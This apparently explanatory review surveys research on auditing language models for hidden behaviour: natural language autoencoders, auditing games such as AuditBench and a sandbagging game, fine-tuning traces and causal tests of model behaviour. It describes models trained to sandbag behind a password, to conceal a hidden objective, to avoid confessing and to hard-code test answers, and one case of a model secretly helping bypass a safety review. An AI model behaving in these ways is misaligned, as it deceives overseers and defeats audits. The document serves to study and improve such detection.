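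Most claims still lack support, as expected, since the new reward doesn't compare claims with the text either. One possible reason for the improvement is that a vague but correct statement can now earn some reward, so inventing a detail adds less. Lek and colleagues have not shown this, and they warn that differences in how they ran the methods limit how much of the improvement they can credit to the new objective.

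### Repair 2: training the audited model

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (July 2026) first tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The score went up because the verbalizer merged and rearranged its sentences, but an independent check of individual claims showed no improvement.

The paper then kept the NLA recipe unchanged and changed the model under study. Its method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors during the model's training. They predict chosen facts from an activation, such as whether a certain word appeared recently. Their errors count towards the model's training loss, so the model learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear predictor can read.

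With artificial texts, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. On Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model, 44–46% of the words the verbalizer reported were in the text, compared with about 6% without RECAP. Probes did much better than the verbalizer. They could also check its claims, scoring 0.96 at ranking true claims above false ones, compared with 0.82 without RECAP.

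The difference was larger when an adversary replaced true words with the false ones that reconstruction penalised least. The probe on the RECAP model still scored 0.95, but the probe on the ordinary model fell to 0.51, about chance. The reconstruction penalty for the false words fell by about 87%, so the reconstruction score would have been a poor way to detect them.

RECAP makes the model slightly worse at predicting text. For 64 chosen words, the loss rose by 0.010 nats, which typically lowers the probability of the correct next token by about 1%. This rise was too small to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14–0.20 nats, which typically lowers that probability by about 13–18%. The developer also has to keep up the extra training, because the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

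For an auditor, RECAP's restrictions matter more than this drawback. Adding RECAP to a finished model requires training the model further, so an outside auditor could not apply it alone. It helps only with facts the developer chose in advance, and for other words the probes did no better than usual. A program can label every text that contains the word "contract", but nobody has reliable labels for "the model suspects a test". Where labels exist, an auditor can use the probe directly and may not need the written description.

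### Repair 3: rewarding true claims

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing took the most direct approach by adding a reward for accuracy to their NLA's training. After 500 steps of normal reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, they trained it for another 50 steps with this extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each description from 1 to 9, checking claims about the original text against that text and claims about what would come next against four possible continuations.

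This substantially increased the share of true claims about the text. Most other test scores changed little, but the NLA became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the model by steering. That loss could matter in an audit, because a reward for agreeing with the text may teach the verbalizer to leave out information that is in the activations but not in the text, such as an injected concept.

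The timing of the reward matters. When Bazzani and Mossing applied a penalty for false claims throughout training, the descriptions became vague and cautious. For a notice about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the standard NLA's description falsely mentioned a student group at UC Berkeley and a club at Loyola Chicago. The description from the NLA trained with the penalty mentioned an academic event, "likely university setting", involving Korean language or culture. The second description is more accurate but would give an auditor less to investigate.

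The extra reward also requires a strong language model to judge large numbers of descriptions, and it covers only claims the judge can check. Under its instructions, the judge neither rewards nor penalizes claims about the model's inner state. An NLA could therefore become much more reliable about the text without becoming any more reliable about the model's motives. Auditors would then have to avoid trusting a claim about deception just because the quotations around it were correct.

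*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proposes training on the comparison used in its experiment, so that a true description must score higher than a slightly altered false one. The draft does not test this idea. To apply it to a model's intentions, researchers would need descriptions they already knew to be true, and the lack of such descriptions made the NLA attractive to begin with.

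### More training can make an NLA less useful

Training the NLA for longer without any of these repairs may improve some descriptions and worsen others. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 runs over 500 steps and found that every test score improved sharply in the first 100. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing secret words and injected concepts, but not at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Their scores for maths methods and book periods fell.

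The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain information about a hint's effect, in which case no amount of training could extract it. The falling scores are a separate problem, and may occur because the verbalizer is replacing useful details with content that helps reconstruction more.

Quotations from the prompt are one possible replacement. When Bazzani and Mossing gave an NLA 12 neighbouring activations at once, its longest word-for-word quotations averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens of the text reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA could therefore score well on both reconstruction and accuracy by copying the prompt, which the auditor already has. Bazzani and Mossing saw no sign that the quotations had hurt their test scores so far.

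A developer who wants to use an NLA in audits therefore needs tests with known answers to decide when to stop training it, and the best stopping point may differ between audit questions.

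## Do explanations help an auditor find hidden behaviour?

An accurate explanation can still be of no help to an auditor, who may already know what it contains or may not see what follows from it. Researchers measure how much a tool helps by running auditing games. One group plants a behaviour, such as a habit of praising one company's staff, in a test model. Auditors who do not know the behaviour then investigate the model for a limited time and report their conclusions. The first group can score the report because it knows what it planted.

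A tool's uplift is the difference in success rate between auditors who have it and auditors who don't. If 9 of 20 auditors succeed with an SAE and 6 of 20 succeed without one, the uplift is 15 percentage points, though with so few auditors the difference could easily be due to chance. Uplift can also be negative, because a tool takes time to use and may lead auditors to pursue a problem that doesn't exist.

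### Four human teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game with human auditors in 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the test model, Marks's team invented an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, about the flaws of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The fake paper listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly prefer, from recipes with chocolate to answers that don't send people to a doctor. They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about the paper, then trained it further to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

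Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), so an audit can succeed against a model that hides its aims. The result is weaker evidence that explanations help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that success at this task in earlier work depended on access to the training data. They cite a follow-up by Bricken and colleagues, who replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, a language model that audits by itself. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the test model, but it failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents about the fake paper. The SAE may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

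### The sandbagging game

Auditors of a real model don't know whether it has any hidden behaviour, so a fair auditing game should include models that have none. The UK AI Security Institute and its partners included such models in a game about sandbagging, in which a model conceals its abilities during a test. For example, a model that could help with cyberattacks might fail a hacking test on purpose, and its developer might then release it with too few safeguards.

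In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a "red team" prepared five models and a "blue team" had to work out which ones were sandbagging. Two were:

- Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion weights, imitated a much smaller Llama unless the prompt began with a password. When asked to count the instruments in a list that included five trombones, it answered 8. With the password it gave the right answer, 11.
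- Oak underperformed only in hacking exercises that required tools.

The other three were benign, but the red team made them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger.

At first the blue team could not train the models, and after spending up to 160 person-hours it classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Its one correct verdict, on Oak, rested partly on a mistake, since the team was 92% confident that Oak was sandbagging on a set of reasoning questions, where it wasn't, and only 75% confident that it was sandbagging on the hacking exercises.

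Reading transcripts misled the team both about models with hidden behaviour and about models without it. Cedar had learned to make the mistakes of a real, weaker model, and the team found nothing suspicious in its answers. An automated transcript reader flagged Baobab, partly for impossible arithmetic and partly because a score of 49.9% looked like an attempt to seem average. The team also found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was a copy of the model they had been given as a trustworthy reference.

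The team based most of its verdicts on how a model's performance changed with the prompt. They expected a sandbagging model to improve sharply under the right instructions, but benign models often improved just as much, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. Cedar improved less than Yew.

The only explanation tool in this phase was a deception probe, which the team trained on activations from models told to play an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's probe scores were high on many of the tests, and no other model showed such a consistent pattern. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were lower when they gave Cedar its password, as expected if the probe had detected the sandbagging.

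The probe also reacted to double negatives in Baobab and Oak. It raised a false alarm about Maple because the team had compared Maple's scores with too few ordinary conversations. It did not work at all on Oak, which the team discovered when they told Oak to underperform and its deception score did not rise. They then discarded the probe for that model.

The team had a correct signal about Cedar but did not act on it. They could not tell whether the probe had learned to detect deception or something else that accompanied it in the training examples. Taylor and colleagues think that relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better predictions. In its own summary, the AI Security Institute calls white-box methods "significantly more promising" than black-box ones. That is fair for Cedar, but one sandbagger detected, one missed and several false alarms are too few results to show how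 often such a probe would be right.

In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They fine-tuned models on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether the scores on that test rose. Cedar's scores rose so much that the team reversed their verdict on it. They also cleared Maple, but their suspicion of Oak fell from 93% to 49% because they had no time to try the method on the hacking exercises. They ended with two correct verdicts out of five.

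Taylor and colleagues later tried the method on Oak, and Oak's hacking score rose by about 35 points. The password restored only 13 points, so the training had probably taught Oak something new as well. The method also raised the benign Baobab's score on science questions by 10 points. It is therefore better at showing what a model can do than whether the model was hiding that ability.

Nobody used SAEs during the game. When the researchers tried them afterwards, they found some suspicious features, but by then they knew which models were sandbagging. They doubt this shows that a blinded team would have won with SAEs.

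### AuditBench

Human auditors are scarce, and they cannot repeat an auditing game once they know the answer. In February 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues published AuditBench, a larger game for investigator agents. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as flattering every user, while others appear only in certain situations. One group of models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, another slightly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another writes code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem.

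Each behaviour appears in four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and then trained the model against confessing in two ways. To plant a behaviour, they used either of these sets of training data:

- Transcripts: 3,000 conversations in which an assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Documents: 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour.

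After this training, many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these confessions and had a language model rewrite them so that they revealed nothing. The milder form of training against confession taught the test model to imitate the rewritten answers. The stricter form, called KTO, also taught it to avoid the original confessions. The KTO models confessed less often, and models trained on transcripts confessed less often than those trained on documents.

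The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the test model and change its system prompt, and in 12 of the 13 settings it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one guess right. The researchers ran each setting 16 times on each model, so the success rates below come from 896 runs per tool.

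| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User-message sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

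The three best tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user-message sampling, it writes the user's next message, and in prefilling, it continues an answer whose first words the auditor has chosen. None of these tools helped when the agent operated it alone. They worked well only when a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results.

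The white-box tools were SAEs, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. One steering vector came from honest and dishonest answers, the other from prompts that had drawn confessions. How much these tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the test model.

| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | White-box tools (average) compared with chat alone |
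|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
| Transcripts | Milder | Within 1 percentage point |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Results differed widely between the tools behind these averages. Steering towards honesty did worse than chat alone on all four types of model, and by 11 points on the easiest. The other four white-box tools averaged about 51% on the easiest models, about 11 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the confession-based steering vector were the strongest. SAEs and the logit lens added little on any type of model.

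Some of the gain on the easiest models may come from tuning the tools to them. During development, the researchers tested the tools on 12 of the models, all with the milder training against confession, and the published success rates appear to include those 12. Such tuning could have helped the black-box tools as well.

The lead of black-box tools also depends heavily on the type of model. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder training against confession, perhaps because those models had learned their behaviour by predicting documents and the tool has them continue text. On the hardest models, trained on transcripts and with KTO, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat alone. The overall results favour black-box tools, but they don't show that any tool works against a model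 that conceals its behaviour well.

AuditBench is also more lenient than a real audit, because the agent can submit nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Every test model has a planted behaviour, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to suspect a model that has none. This kind of mistake hurt the blue team most in the sandbagging game.

### Why a useful signal may not help the auditor

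Some tools that revealed relevant information in separate tests did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They contrast it with a case in which sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did help. The model expressed scepticism whenever a conversation turned to specific AI legislation, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 of 16 with SAEs.

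The SAE showed active features related to AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about different areas of policy and found that it opposed regulation only when it concerned AI. Auditors hope explanations will work this way, by pointing to a topic so that ordinary questions can confirm the behaviour. However, the agent did better with activation oracles (14 of 16), and with prefilling or text completion with generated prompts (15 of 16 each). The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to develop the tools. And since they tested 672 combinations of a model and an extra tool, chance alone could produce a few jumps as large as the one from 1 to 8.

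In other cases, the agent made little use of its tool. In two thirds of the runs where it could use text completion without generated prompts, it never did. When it could prefill answers, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new. An SAE or an NLA could be similarly unhelpful if an auditor runs it only on a few uninformative prompts.

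Tools also drew the agent away from investigations that would have succeeded. Petri's transcripts came mostly from high-stakes scenarios about sabotage, and agents that read its summaries questioned the test model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agent used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model had a goal of self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often produced false confessions of misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. An NLA that wrongly mentions deception could waste an auditor's time in much the same way.

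Finally, the agent sometimes had the right clue and did not understand it. One model passed programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The SAE had a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which is close to the hidden behaviour. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not check for hard-coded answers. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent reported it as sycophancy.

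The AuditBench agent had a harder task than the models in the guessing test by Karvonen and colleagues. Those models only had to explain a behaviour they were told about, while the agent had to discover the behaviour, and there are far more possible behaviours than likely causes for one of them. The agent was also a weaker model than auditors can use today. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that differences in how tools are set up may matter less as agents improve, so some of these failures may be due to the agent rather than the tools.

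An auditor who suspects a particular behaviour can test for it by training the model. Limited-parameter fine-tuning updates only a small share of the weights, using blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should learn to show it openly with less training than a model that doesn't. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on seven AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. All seven had been trained with the hardest combination, transcripts and KTO.

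The examples only had to be related to the planted behaviour. For the model that was sceptical of AI legislation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged companies to release frontier models quickly. The method distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen model, most clearly when it updated 10–20% of the trainable weights. The results may somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Kane and colleagues had selected models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method also works only if the auditor already suspects the right topic. An SAE feature or an NLA description could suggest that topic, but nobody has yet reported testing either one with this method.

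### Finding a root cause with an NLA

AuditBench did not test NLAs, which Anthropic introduced three months later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on the Haiku 3.5 model that had learned to produce what reward models rate highly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had no information about the original game. It had to find the root cause of the model's behaviour and list as many of its odd habits as it could. For the root cause, the investigator had to show that the model had learned that its habits matched documented flaws of reward models. Reporting that the model put chocolate in recipes was not enough.

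In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, received one with chocolate and applied the NLA to the response. Some descriptions identified the chocolate as an example of known reward-model biases, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. On some prompts, the NLA's output included the fake Oxford study by name, although the NLA's own training data did not contain the documents about it.

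According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data found the root cause in 12–15% of runs with an NLA and in under 3% without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. SAEs trained on the same generic data did not help. They had features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

This is the clearest evidence so far that written explanations can help auditors, but the agents still failed in more than five runs out of six. The result also depended on the choice of layer, which would be hard for auditors of a new model. The researchers trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model, where an earlier study had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained two thirds of the way through, the depth the researchers used in their main experiments, mentioned specific habits but not reward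 models. An auditor without the earlier study might well have chosen the wrong layer and missed the objective.

The verbalizer may also have supplied the connection in its descriptions from its own memory, because it was a copy of the test model and so had already learned about the fake study. An auditor who only wants to find the hidden objective can use the clue either way, and could build an NLA from a real model the same way. But the successful runs do not prove that the model was thinking about reward models while it wrote the recipe.

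The scoring may have favoured the NLA a little, because the researchers who developed the tool also adjusted the grading. The adjustment was a reasonable correction to an earlier method, which gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's internals. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, changed the instructions until the automatic grader agreed with them, and then kept the instructions fixed for all the runs.

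Access to the right training data was more useful than the NLA. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately. The NLA gave no benefit here and was almost a distraction. Agents with data from all stages of training did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and searched mostly there, but the NLA did help them.

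NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. They mainly helped the agents trace habits they had already noticed to their cause. AuditBench measured whether an agent could discover the behaviour at all, so the two results are compatible. Simple conversation may be enough to notice many behaviours, while an explanation from inside the model helps show what they have in common. To confirm this, researchers would have to give agents NLAs on the AuditBench models and compare their results with those of agents using the best black-box tools.

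### How explanations affect the reader's judgement

A person or a language model has to read each explanation and decide how far to trust it. Researchers studied this with human readers years before NLAs existed. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews these older studies, in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system and explanations such as charts of the most important inputs:

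- Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people accept more wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of person and AI.
- Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people were less accurate with two common kinds of explanation than with the raw data alone.
- Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations did not teach people when to rely on the AI and when not to.
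- Buçinca and colleagues (2021) attributed such problems to overreliance and studied designs that make people think before they accept the AI's answer.

The tools used in these studies are now outdated, and the participants were not searching for hidden behaviour. However, the studies do show that people can find an explanation helpful without making better decisions.

In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues tested whether the same holds for explanations written by language models. A small forecasting program predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, and a standard method called SHAP calculated how much each input had raised or lowered the forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these numbers into short narratives, using a procedure that had scored highly for plausibility, coherence and clarity in an earlier study. The same two models then acted as readers, answering questions about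 the forecasts with either the numbers alone or both the numbers and the narrative.

| Reader's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the forecast's error was | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a control narrative about a different week | 45.0% | 47.9% (control: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast would change if an input changed | 53.3% | 57.9% |
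| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a forecast from corrupted data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows is statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the narratives. In the task with five examples, the odds of a correct answer with narratives could plausibly be between 0.75 and 4.6 times the odds without them.

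The control narrative described the wrong week, so any confidence it added would have come from the presence of text rather than its content. Readers' average confidence was 3.90 out of 5 with the control narrative, 3.95 with the correct narrative and 3.81 with neither. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the evidence is suggestive at best, since the differences are small and the increase from the control narrative narrowly missed statistical significance.

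The result for corrupted data is much stronger. The researchers changed the records of past consumption so that cold weeks looked unusually low and warm weeks unusually high. Readers wrongly accepted 70% of the resulting forecasts as reliable without a narrative and 85% with one. The narratives also slightly raised acceptance of forecasts from correct data, from 95.0% to 98.3%. They therefore made readers more trusting of all the forecasts without helping them tell good ones from bad.

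The narratives described the SHAP numbers correctly. The forecasts were wrong because the data were wrong, but a fluent account of how the program had used the data seems to have made the results look normal. An auditor could similarly read a good description of a model's reasoning and fail to notice that the model should not have been in that situation. More faithful explanations would not prevent this kind of error.

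It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety audits, because the subject was electricity forecasting and the readers were two older language models. Lukassen and colleagues think people may be even more easily reassured by fluent text, but they tested no human readers. They suggest putting a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, but they have not tested this either.

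## Do the results carry over to behaviour that nobody planted?

The hidden behaviours in auditing games usually come from narrow fine-tuning, in which all the training examples concern one behaviour. Faults that nobody planted develop during much longer training on very varied data. If narrow fine-tuning changes activations in ways that ordinary training does not, a tool could succeed in the games and still fail in a real audit.

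### The trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such a change with a simple method. They took 10,000 pieces of ordinary text that had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, and ran both the original model and its fine-tuned version on them. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

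δ = average of (h of the fine-tuned model − h of the original)

δ revealed the trained subject, which shows that fine-tuning had changed the model even where that subject did not come up. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, a tool that converts δ into tokens returned words such as "culinary". When the researchers added δ to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a cake baking method.

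They then gave this information to an investigator agent, GPT-5, and had it study 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. The agent identified at least the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, using no more than five prompts. An agent without the information did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the information earned high grades on the finer details for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

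Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. When every training text is about cakes, a constant push towards cake-related words lowers the training loss on all of them. The push never raises the loss, because no training text is about anything else, so the model has no reason to learn when the push is appropriate. To test this, they removed the push while the model was running. With u as the direction of δ, scaled to length 1, the replacement is

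new h = h + (u · h_original − u · h) · u

If the fine-tuned model scores 3 along this direction and the original scores 0.5, the activation moves back by 2.5 and otherwise stays the same. This made all three small models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts. It also made two of them better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift from fine-tuning had been harming those predictions. The third, a Gemma model, had changed so much in fine-tuning that restoring the original's values along any direction tended to disrupt it.

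A constant push helps a model less when it also trains on unrelated texts. Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the trace considerably. When there were equal numbers of both, the agents' average grade fell below the level for naming the broad subject. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially a Llama model.

Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad fine-tuning, the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This is the result that matters most for auditors, because a real model's unwanted habits come from broad training. A tool that works by detecting the trace of narrow fine-tuning may therefore find nothing comparable in a real model.

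### Same behaviour, different training

Safety researchers call a model with a planted behaviour a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice of biology. In July 2026, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the choice of training method affects what interpretability tools can find. They planted three harmless behaviours in two small models of about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3:

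- eight false beliefs about baking cakes, for example that the oven should be at 450°F and the butter frozen
- a preference for Italian dishes when the conversation is about food
- a habit of mentioning submarines when the conversation is about the military

They used seven training methods. Six start from a finished model, as most auditing games do, and train it on conversations that show the behaviour, documents that mention it indirectly, or pairs of answers in which the answer with the behaviour counts as better. Each kind of data is used alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

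The seventh method is meant to be more realistic. OLMo's developers have published its training data, so the researchers could repeat one of its original training stages. This stage uses about 378,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers worked the behaviour into fewer than 2.5% of them. The model then learns the behaviour alongside everything else the stage teaches. For Gemma, the researchers added the same stage to the finished model.

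Combining three behaviours, two base models and seven methods gives 42 models. Another 19 repeat some of these with reordered or newly generated data, for a total of 61.

A model might be easier to read simply because it shows its behaviour more often. The researchers therefore adjusted the training until the models in each group showed the behaviour about equally often on relevant prompts. The OLMo models showed it in 23–31% of replies for the cake beliefs, 9–15% for Italian food and 75–81% for submarines. The behaviour almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. AuditBench also planted each behaviour in several ways, but without this control, so some of the differences between its versions may reflect how strongly the models showed the behaviour.

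Finally, the researchers made 96 further models by distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the replies of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. Student and teacher always came from different base models. The researchers excluded nine students, mostly because their teachers' behaviour was too easy to spot from ordinary replies, and reported results for the other 87.

An activation oracle described how each model's activations differed from those of an earlier version on prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An investigator model that had not been told the behaviour then tried to name it from these descriptions.

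| Models | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| All models trained directly | 41.1% |
| Only those trained by the more realistic method | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained on pairs of answers | 5.6% |

The averages hide large differences within each group, and no method was always the easiest or hardest to read. The order changed between behaviours, and sometimes between OLMo and Gemma. The most consistent result was that the realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for nearly every group, with both oracles and steering. The logit lens was an exception, doing comparatively well on the realistic version of the Italian food model.

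Chance variation in training probably doesn't explain these differences. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the OLMo cake models with the data in a different order, most scores barely changed. But the realistic method uses far more examples than the others, makes smaller changes to the weights, and gives the behaviour a more natural setting. The experiment does not separate these factors, so nobody knows which makes the behaviour harder to read.

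The researchers suggest that distilled models are hard to read because they are never trained on the artificial texts. A student is trained only on its teacher's replies, where the behaviour appears in the teacher's usual style. The researchers did not test this explanation, and it does not fit well with the students of teachers that had no special training and showed the behaviour only because they were prompted to. Those students were comparatively easy to read, although some also showed the behaviour in unrelated conversations, which may have made them easier.

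The two studies found different effects from mixing. Szablewski and colleagues made eight comparisons with oracles on OLMo, and adding unrelated data clearly lowered the success rate in two, clearly raised it in two and made little difference in four. One possible reason for the difference between the studies is that their mixed and unmixed models showed the behaviour equally often, whereas mixing in the earlier study had also weakened the planted beliefs. The two studies also used different tools and training data, and about 36% of one dataset used for mixing in the later study consisted of duplicates. Whatever the reason, a developer of auditing games cannot assume that mixing makes a test model realistic.

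The tools generally did best when they could subtract the activations of an earlier version of the model. Auditors of a frontier model may have no suitable version to compare it with. If they have one, the difference will reflect everything the model learned in between, rather than just one planted habit.

Tests on models this small, with harmless behaviours, cannot show how well the tools would find deception in a frontier model. The researchers also changed only one stage of training, and they expect behaviours from earlier stages to be harder still to detect, but have not tested this. They did establish that a tool's success on one kind of test model does not reliably predict its success on another, even when both models behave alike. This uncertainty also affects the best result for NLAs so far, the search for the root cause of a hidden objective, which used a single fine-tuned model.

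### Finding natural behaviours and their causes

A more direct approach is to test the tools on behaviour that nobody planted. The difficulty is that researchers then have no answer to score against. Karvonen and colleagues get around this by asking what would change the behaviour, which they can find out by experiment. They call their procedure CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

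1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between users and chatbots, 30 times each.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It then writes a yes/no question that detects the behaviour in a single reply.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt in 10 to 15 different ways, collects 30 new replies each time and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate model answers the yes/no question, which stays the same throughout.
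4. **Verify.** A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the agent's explanation. Only investigations with high scores remain.

One investigation concerned a programming error by Gemma-3-27B. A user had asked it to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min), which computes

floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies, often after working through each step correctly.

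The agent suspected that the names "max" and "min" caused the error, because they suggest the limits of a range and the function does not use them that way. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30 replies. Further edits showed how the two names combined to cause the error and ruled out other explanations.

| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the error (approximate) |
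|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| "max" and "min" become "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed | 7% |
| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Original names, with a comment explaining what each one does | 73% |
| The function alone, without the rest of the script | 93% |

This required no access to the model's internals. The explanation is more useful than a plausible guess such as "the model is bad at arithmetic" because it predicts which new prompts will cause the error.

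The method can also find causes of behaviour that matters more for safety. In another case, a model helped an employee get around a safety review in secret. The investigation traced this to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold".

### Testing the tools on natural behaviour

To turn these investigations into a test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims in a fixed form: that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had shifted the rate by at least 50 points and as false if the shift was 15 points or less, and left out everything in between. Renaming "max" and "min" shifted the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit counts as true. The false claims are not easy to dismiss, because they come from edits that the agent had considered promising enough to try.

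The wide gap between 15 and 50 points helps protect against chance variation. With 30 replies before the edit and 30 after, a measured drop from 75% to 25% has a standard error of about 11 points. The real shift could be somewhat smaller than 50 points, but is unlikely to be below 30. The researchers also had another agent repeat each edit, and about 90% of the claims held up. They removed claims that had vague causes or relied on edits that changed several things at once, which left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about the smaller Qwen3-8B.

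A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it had only the conversation. In others it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools. It could question an activation oracle, or it could choose up to 32 tokens per call and read, for each token, either an NLA's descriptions or the 15 most active SAE features. The scores below are for the claims about Gemma and measure how well the predictor ranked true claims above false ones (0.5 is chance).

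| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and Gemini did much worse with the NLA. With Opus as the predictor, the tools did not help on Qwen3-8B either. The result stayed the same when the researchers allowed more or fewer tool calls, used claims they had earlier filtered out, or let Qwen3-8B reason in writing before it answered. They also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the instructions and settings for each tool, but this did not help. Bad luck or poor settings are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

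### Why the tools did not help

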